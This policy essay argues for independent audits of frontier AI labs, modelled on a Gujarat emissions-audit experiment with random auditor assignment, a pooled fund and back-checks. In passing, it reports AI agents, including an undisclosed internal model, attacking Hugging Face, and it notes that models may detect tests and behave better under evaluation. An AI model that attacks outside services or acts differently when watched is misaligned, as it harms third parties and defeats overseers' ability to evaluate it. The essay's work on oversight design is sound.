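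Readers still had to rely on OpenAI for everything outside METR's scope. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. One of the main subjects of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, was what OpenAI had not yet disclosed. Soon after OpenAI first disclosed the attack, and before either report appeared, METR called for labs to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the lab's investigation. METR would be an obvious candidate for this work, but the proposal is good regardless of who does it.

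### New laws and promises

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator based at the lab would hear about problems that an occasional visitor wouldn't know to ask about. That would help with the problem Wagner described at Meta, where people answered questions but volunteered little. However, an evaluator who spends every day with the lab's staff may become reluctant to embarrass them.

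Later that month, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. But it is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's report can drop the auditor or leave the accord.

Illinois's SB 315 makes an outside audit a legal duty, which is stronger than a promise because a lab can't abandon it when the findings become awkward. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Another 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed a registry of AI auditors, run by a state agency that could receive complaints about them.

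| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who can end the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, by hiring someone else |
| The Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool | The researchers and the regulator |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, with free computing from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the lab | Depends on the evaluator's rules | The lab |
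| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | The company |
| SB 813, 2025 version | The developer, from an approved list | Presumably the developer | The developer, or the state by withdrawing approval |

Gujarat's old audit system had a court order, certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client and severe penalties, yet almost three in ten readings were false passes. A law that requires audits and sets up a registry of auditors would reproduce most of that system. In SB 315 or any similar law, the rule on who hires the auditor may matter more than the audit requirement itself. SB 813's approved list would have had a similar weakness, because certifiers competing for customers have a reason to be lenient.

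### Could the Gujarat design work for AI?

A public agency could apply the Gujarat design to six AI labs. It would certify auditors and, for each lab, exclude those with ties to it and assign one of the rest at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where auditors need time to learn how a client works, so the agency might choose three years. The labs would pay into a fund by a fixed formula, and the fund would pay the auditors' fees and computing costs. A different team would repeat a random fifth of the tests.

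The fund is the easiest part to copy, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* already proposes one. It calls for labs to pool money for outside assessments, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small, and for the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund. That might raise money quickly, but the Forum belongs to the labs, and labs shouldn't run the fund that pays their assessors. In Gujarat, the plants did not run the pool that paid their auditors.

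Random assignment is harder for AI labs because there are so few auditors. In Gujarat, between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year. If only four could audit a leading AI lab, and two were excluded because they had done paid work for it, the lab would know it was getting one of the other two and could be generous to both in the meantime. The agency would also hesitate to punish a bad auditor, since removing one of the four would cut its capacity by a quarter. Duflo and her co-authors note that a small group of auditors might guard their reputations more carefully, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight.

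The small number of labs limits back-checks. If the agency repeated a fifth of all audits, six labs would produce about one repeat a year, and an auditor with a single client would face one every five years on average. Repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit works much better, because the agency would then have a 67 percent chance of repeating at least one result from an auditor who shaded five (1 − 0.8⁵). But six audits would still be too few to reveal the kind of pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors, whose readings bunched just below the limit at plant after plant.

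AI models are easier to check than a plant's emissions in one respect. Emissions change from day to day, so an auditor and a back-checker may get different readings even if both are honest. A lab can save an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same tests on it months later, though the auditors would need proof that the copy was the model the lab actually used. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could run cleaner that day, which is why the back-checks were unannounced. But an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, even if the lab had no warning of the test.

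The full design would put labs' secrets at risk. Each lab would have to open its most valuable models to an auditor, a back-checking team and, after a few years, their successors. Every additional person could leak something, and an auditor that moved from one lab to another would still know the first lab's secrets. The conflict-of-interest rules for federally funded research centers address part of this problem by barring the centers from selling competing products. The regulator also has to know what there is to audit. Gujarat's board had a list of plants, and a smokestack is hard to hide. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an internal model that the public didn't know existed.

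Paying auditors for accuracy may not work for AI. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment to measure soot and dust against a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. There is no comparable measurement of whether a model would deceive its owners or help someone build a weapon. Two competent teams could disagree because they had chosen different tests. Paying auditors to match the back-checkers would then reward conformity, including any blind spots they shared. It would be safer to limit accuracy pay to claims that another team can reproduce, such as how often a model completed a specified attack.

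An honest audit also needs someone with the power to act on it. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's board had cut off power or water at about a tenth of the plants in the study. The plants that later cleaned up were mostly those with the most to fear from an accurate report. Under the White House accord, nobody would have the legal power to make a lab withdraw a model, even if an auditor found it far more dangerous than the lab had claimed.
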